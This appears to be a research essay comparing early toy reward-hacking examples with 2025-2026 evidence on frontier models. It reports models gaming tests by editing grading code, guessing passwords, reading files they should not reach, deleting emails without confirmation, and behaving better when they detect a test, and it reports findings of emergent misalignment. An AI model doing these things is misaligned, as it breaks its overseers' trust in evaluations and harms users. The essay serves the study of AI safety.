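We can compare these findings with what people concluded from the toy cases before 2021. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues took reward hacking in many domains as a sign of a general problem, and expected it to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Krakovna and colleagues expected better algorithms to find more intricate exploits, and warned that agents might interfere with their own scoring. Those who blamed faulty simulators and scores expected repairs to work.

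| Inference | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of systems will cheat | Every model AISI tested made attempts, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found cheating in coding and other settings | Right |
| Cheating will grow with complexity | It rises with the difficulty of the task, but not consistently with the ability of the model | Half right |
| Stronger agents will find flaws that weaker ones miss | Older Claude models missed flaws in training environments that a newer one exploited | Right |
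| Agents will interfere with their own scoring | Thaman found models that changed the code used to measure them | Right |
| Repairs will stop the exploits | They stop many successes, but not all attempts | Half right |

The inference about complexity combined two claims, that harder tasks bring more exploits and that more capable models do too. The evidence supports the first. All 13 of Thaman's models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, and even the two that had never cheated on the ordinary versions did so 1.2% and 1.8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines but 100 points for those over 25,000, though honest mistakes also widen that gap. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, since stronger models had smaller gaps on average and AISI saw no clear trend with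 capability.

Anthropic provides the best evidence that stronger agents find more flaws. It had checked its training environments with older models, which missed some of the hacks that Mythos 5.1 then found. It later learned that weaker models could find more of these hacks when given much more computation and better instructions, so people could have foreseen at least some of them with more effort.

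Repairs have worked well in tests that measured whether exploits succeeded. After Thaman protected the grading files, limited what models could read and checked each step, the rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. In Gui's tests there was no answer to find, but most models looked for one anyway. Gui thinks they had learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. Gui did not test this directly, but it fits the results on training by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. A toy agent would probably also keep trying an old exploit if researchers stopped its training and then repaired its world. The classical repairs looked more effective partly because the search continued afterward and could find something else that scored well.

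Three inferences from toy cases were right and two were half right, which is a good record, but it overstates how well toy cases predict the behavior of frontier AI. The list was compiled after the results were known, and a different selection could have scored worse. The successful inferences were also very broad. None of them gave a rate or a date, so cheating in 1% of runs would have counted as a success just as much as cheating in 50%.

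### When narrow training changes behavior elsewhere

Surprises in toy worlds gave little reason to expect an important finding about language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

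Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. This is better evidence of surprise than most of the classical anecdotes, because they did not yet know the outcome when they answered. But we still don't know what probability they would have given the real results in a forecast before the experiment.

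Thaman describes two related findings from 2025. Taylor and colleagues found that models trained on low-stakes reward hacks also hacked in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks could also become deceptive and sabotage work, at least under some conditions.

Someone who knew the hide-and-seek experiment would probably have expected the opposite, because those agents' long practice at building shelters didn't carry over even to a slightly different shelter task. A possible explanation is that a language model, unlike those agents, plays a character, and it uses much the same internal machinery for code, advice and conversation, including whatever represents that character. Training that changes the character in one area could then change it in others.

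Habits can also spread less dramatically. In a small fraction of the computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1, the model faced a login screen but had no password, and training rewarded guesses such as "admin123". When Anthropic then tested the model in environments that hadn't rewarded guessing, it tried to guess the login details in every run. Other Claude models did the same, so this training run can't be the only cause. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or left an opening for it, and removed those environments from future runs until it could improve them.

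Other failures involve no flawed score. Sheth and colleagues describe a user who told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software condensed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction. The agent continued its task without that rule and started deleting emails. Collections of reward hacks would have been little help in predicting this failure.

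### Whether capability brings sudden change

If behavior changes gradually as models improve, developers can watch the trend and prepare. A sudden change would give them much less warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found several in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which tested agents of different abilities in four simulated settings with flawed rewards. In one setting, agents controlled some of the cars near a highway ramp and were rewarded for the average speed of traffic, although the designers wanted short journeys. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway. Those with larger networks learned to block the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast while other cars waited. This raised the flawed reward but sharply lowered the true one. Someone who had tested only small networks would have seen no trend that pointed to this change.

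At about the same time, researchers were debating whether language models gained abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, and the digits are independent, its chance of full credit is p¹⁰:

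| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole number right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's ability to write digits correctly improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A forecaster who tracked accuracy on individual digits could have predicted the rise.

This doesn't settle the matter, because people often care about the score that jumps. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found that on some tasks models stayed near chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even when the score gave partial credit.

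Recent evidence on cheating shows fewer jumps than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. Anthropic sampled episodes throughout the training of Mythos 5.1 and found a roughly stable rate of rewarded cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models only before and after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether cheating rose suddenly or gradually during it.

Thaman did find a jump in exploits, but it has a plausible explanation. When models had to do several steps in a row, exploits rose moderately as the number of steps grew to four, then sharply at five. The fifth step was the first that the evaluator checked against hidden data, so the models could no longer verify their own work. Someone who had read the task design might have predicted trouble at that point. Thaman also proposes that well-behaved models begin to cheat once a task passes a threshold of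 complexity. But Thaman tested only two levels of difficulty, with an honest solution typically taking 12 actions in the ordinary versions and 23 in the harder ones, so we can't tell a threshold from a steady rise.

The clearest recent candidate for a sudden change is a fall in cheating when models are told they are being tested. When peralice told models that they were in a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. Only four days earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested. The test used one environment and took a couple of days. Comparing two released versions also can't show whether the change was abrupt during training.

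Developers take seriously the possibility that frontier AI will also behave in surprising ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that, as models grow, their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly.

### How well people forecast frontier models

Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is one of the easiest things to forecast. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted quite well how GPT-4 would do on part of a coding benchmark, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On a reasoning test called hindsight neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

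Forecasts of progress across the whole field of AI have mostly been too low, as Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. For example, in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

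Forecasts that are consistently too low don't show that progress is inherently unpredictable, because forecasters can raise their estimates to correct for the error. But a correction based on past misses may not work next time.

Cheating makes these forecasts harder to score. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's chart of these horizons has been the leading exhibit for rapid progress in AI. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it treated the cheating:

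| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites METR's earlier finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take more than two and a half years. Two forecasters with identical data could therefore disagree by years about when a prediction came true. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

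Rare behavior is even harder to forecast. If a behavior doesn't occur in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions, so a behavior that never appeared could still occur in about one in 1,400 sessions, or about 730 times a day in a product with a million daily sessions. This estimate assumes that the audit resembles ordinary use, which Anthropic says it does not.

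In one of thousands of trials by an outside partner, Claude Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its records and found that an earlier model had done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic calls the difficulty of characterizing very rare behavior "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations". In a separate post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that it is still hard to reliably identify the most worrying behaviors before release.

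Estimating the probability of a rare behavior can work better than counting how often it occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a set was to produce a particular harmful output, even if the model never produced it. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the set grew, which let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. But someone has to name the behavior first, and the method works only if the later prompts resemble the earlier ones.

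A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measure from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge using readings from inside the model concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected its behavior. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema notes, Anthropic says little about whether the effect made behavior better or worse, so it is hard to know how to adjust a forecast for it.

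### Where the toy record has helped

The toy cases have helped people predict how frontier AI would behave, but only in broad terms. A developer who had read Krakovna's list in 2020 would have had good reason to keep answers out of the model's reach, protect the scoring code and compare visible scores with hidden ones, all precautions that still work.

Toy cases have been far less useful for predicting results. No one could have predicted from twitching swimmers or GenProg whether a frontier model would cheat in 0% or 14% of runs, or that one company's rates would fall while another's stayed level. Toy cases have also given only occasional hints about how models would cheat. Memorizing test inputs is an old trick, but guessing passwords at a login screen and reasoning about how people build benchmarks depend on knowledge that no toy agent had.

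An experiment could change this verdict. Before a developer trains a model on a new set of environments, two groups of forecasters would receive the same documentation, and one would also receive the classical cases. Both groups would list the exploits they expected and estimate how often each would occur. If the group with the cases estimated the rates better, the cases would also be useful for predicting results. If it did no better even at naming the kinds of exploit, the apparent success of the old inferences would probably be hindsight.

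Developers could also test the case for transfer directly by training several strong models on tasks with known flaws, using many seeds, and checking whether the models exploit the flaws they notice. If the models reliably don't, even when cheating would earn more reward, then knowing what people want makes the difference that critics of transfer expect, and the toy cases are a poor guide even to the kind of behavior to expect from frontier models.
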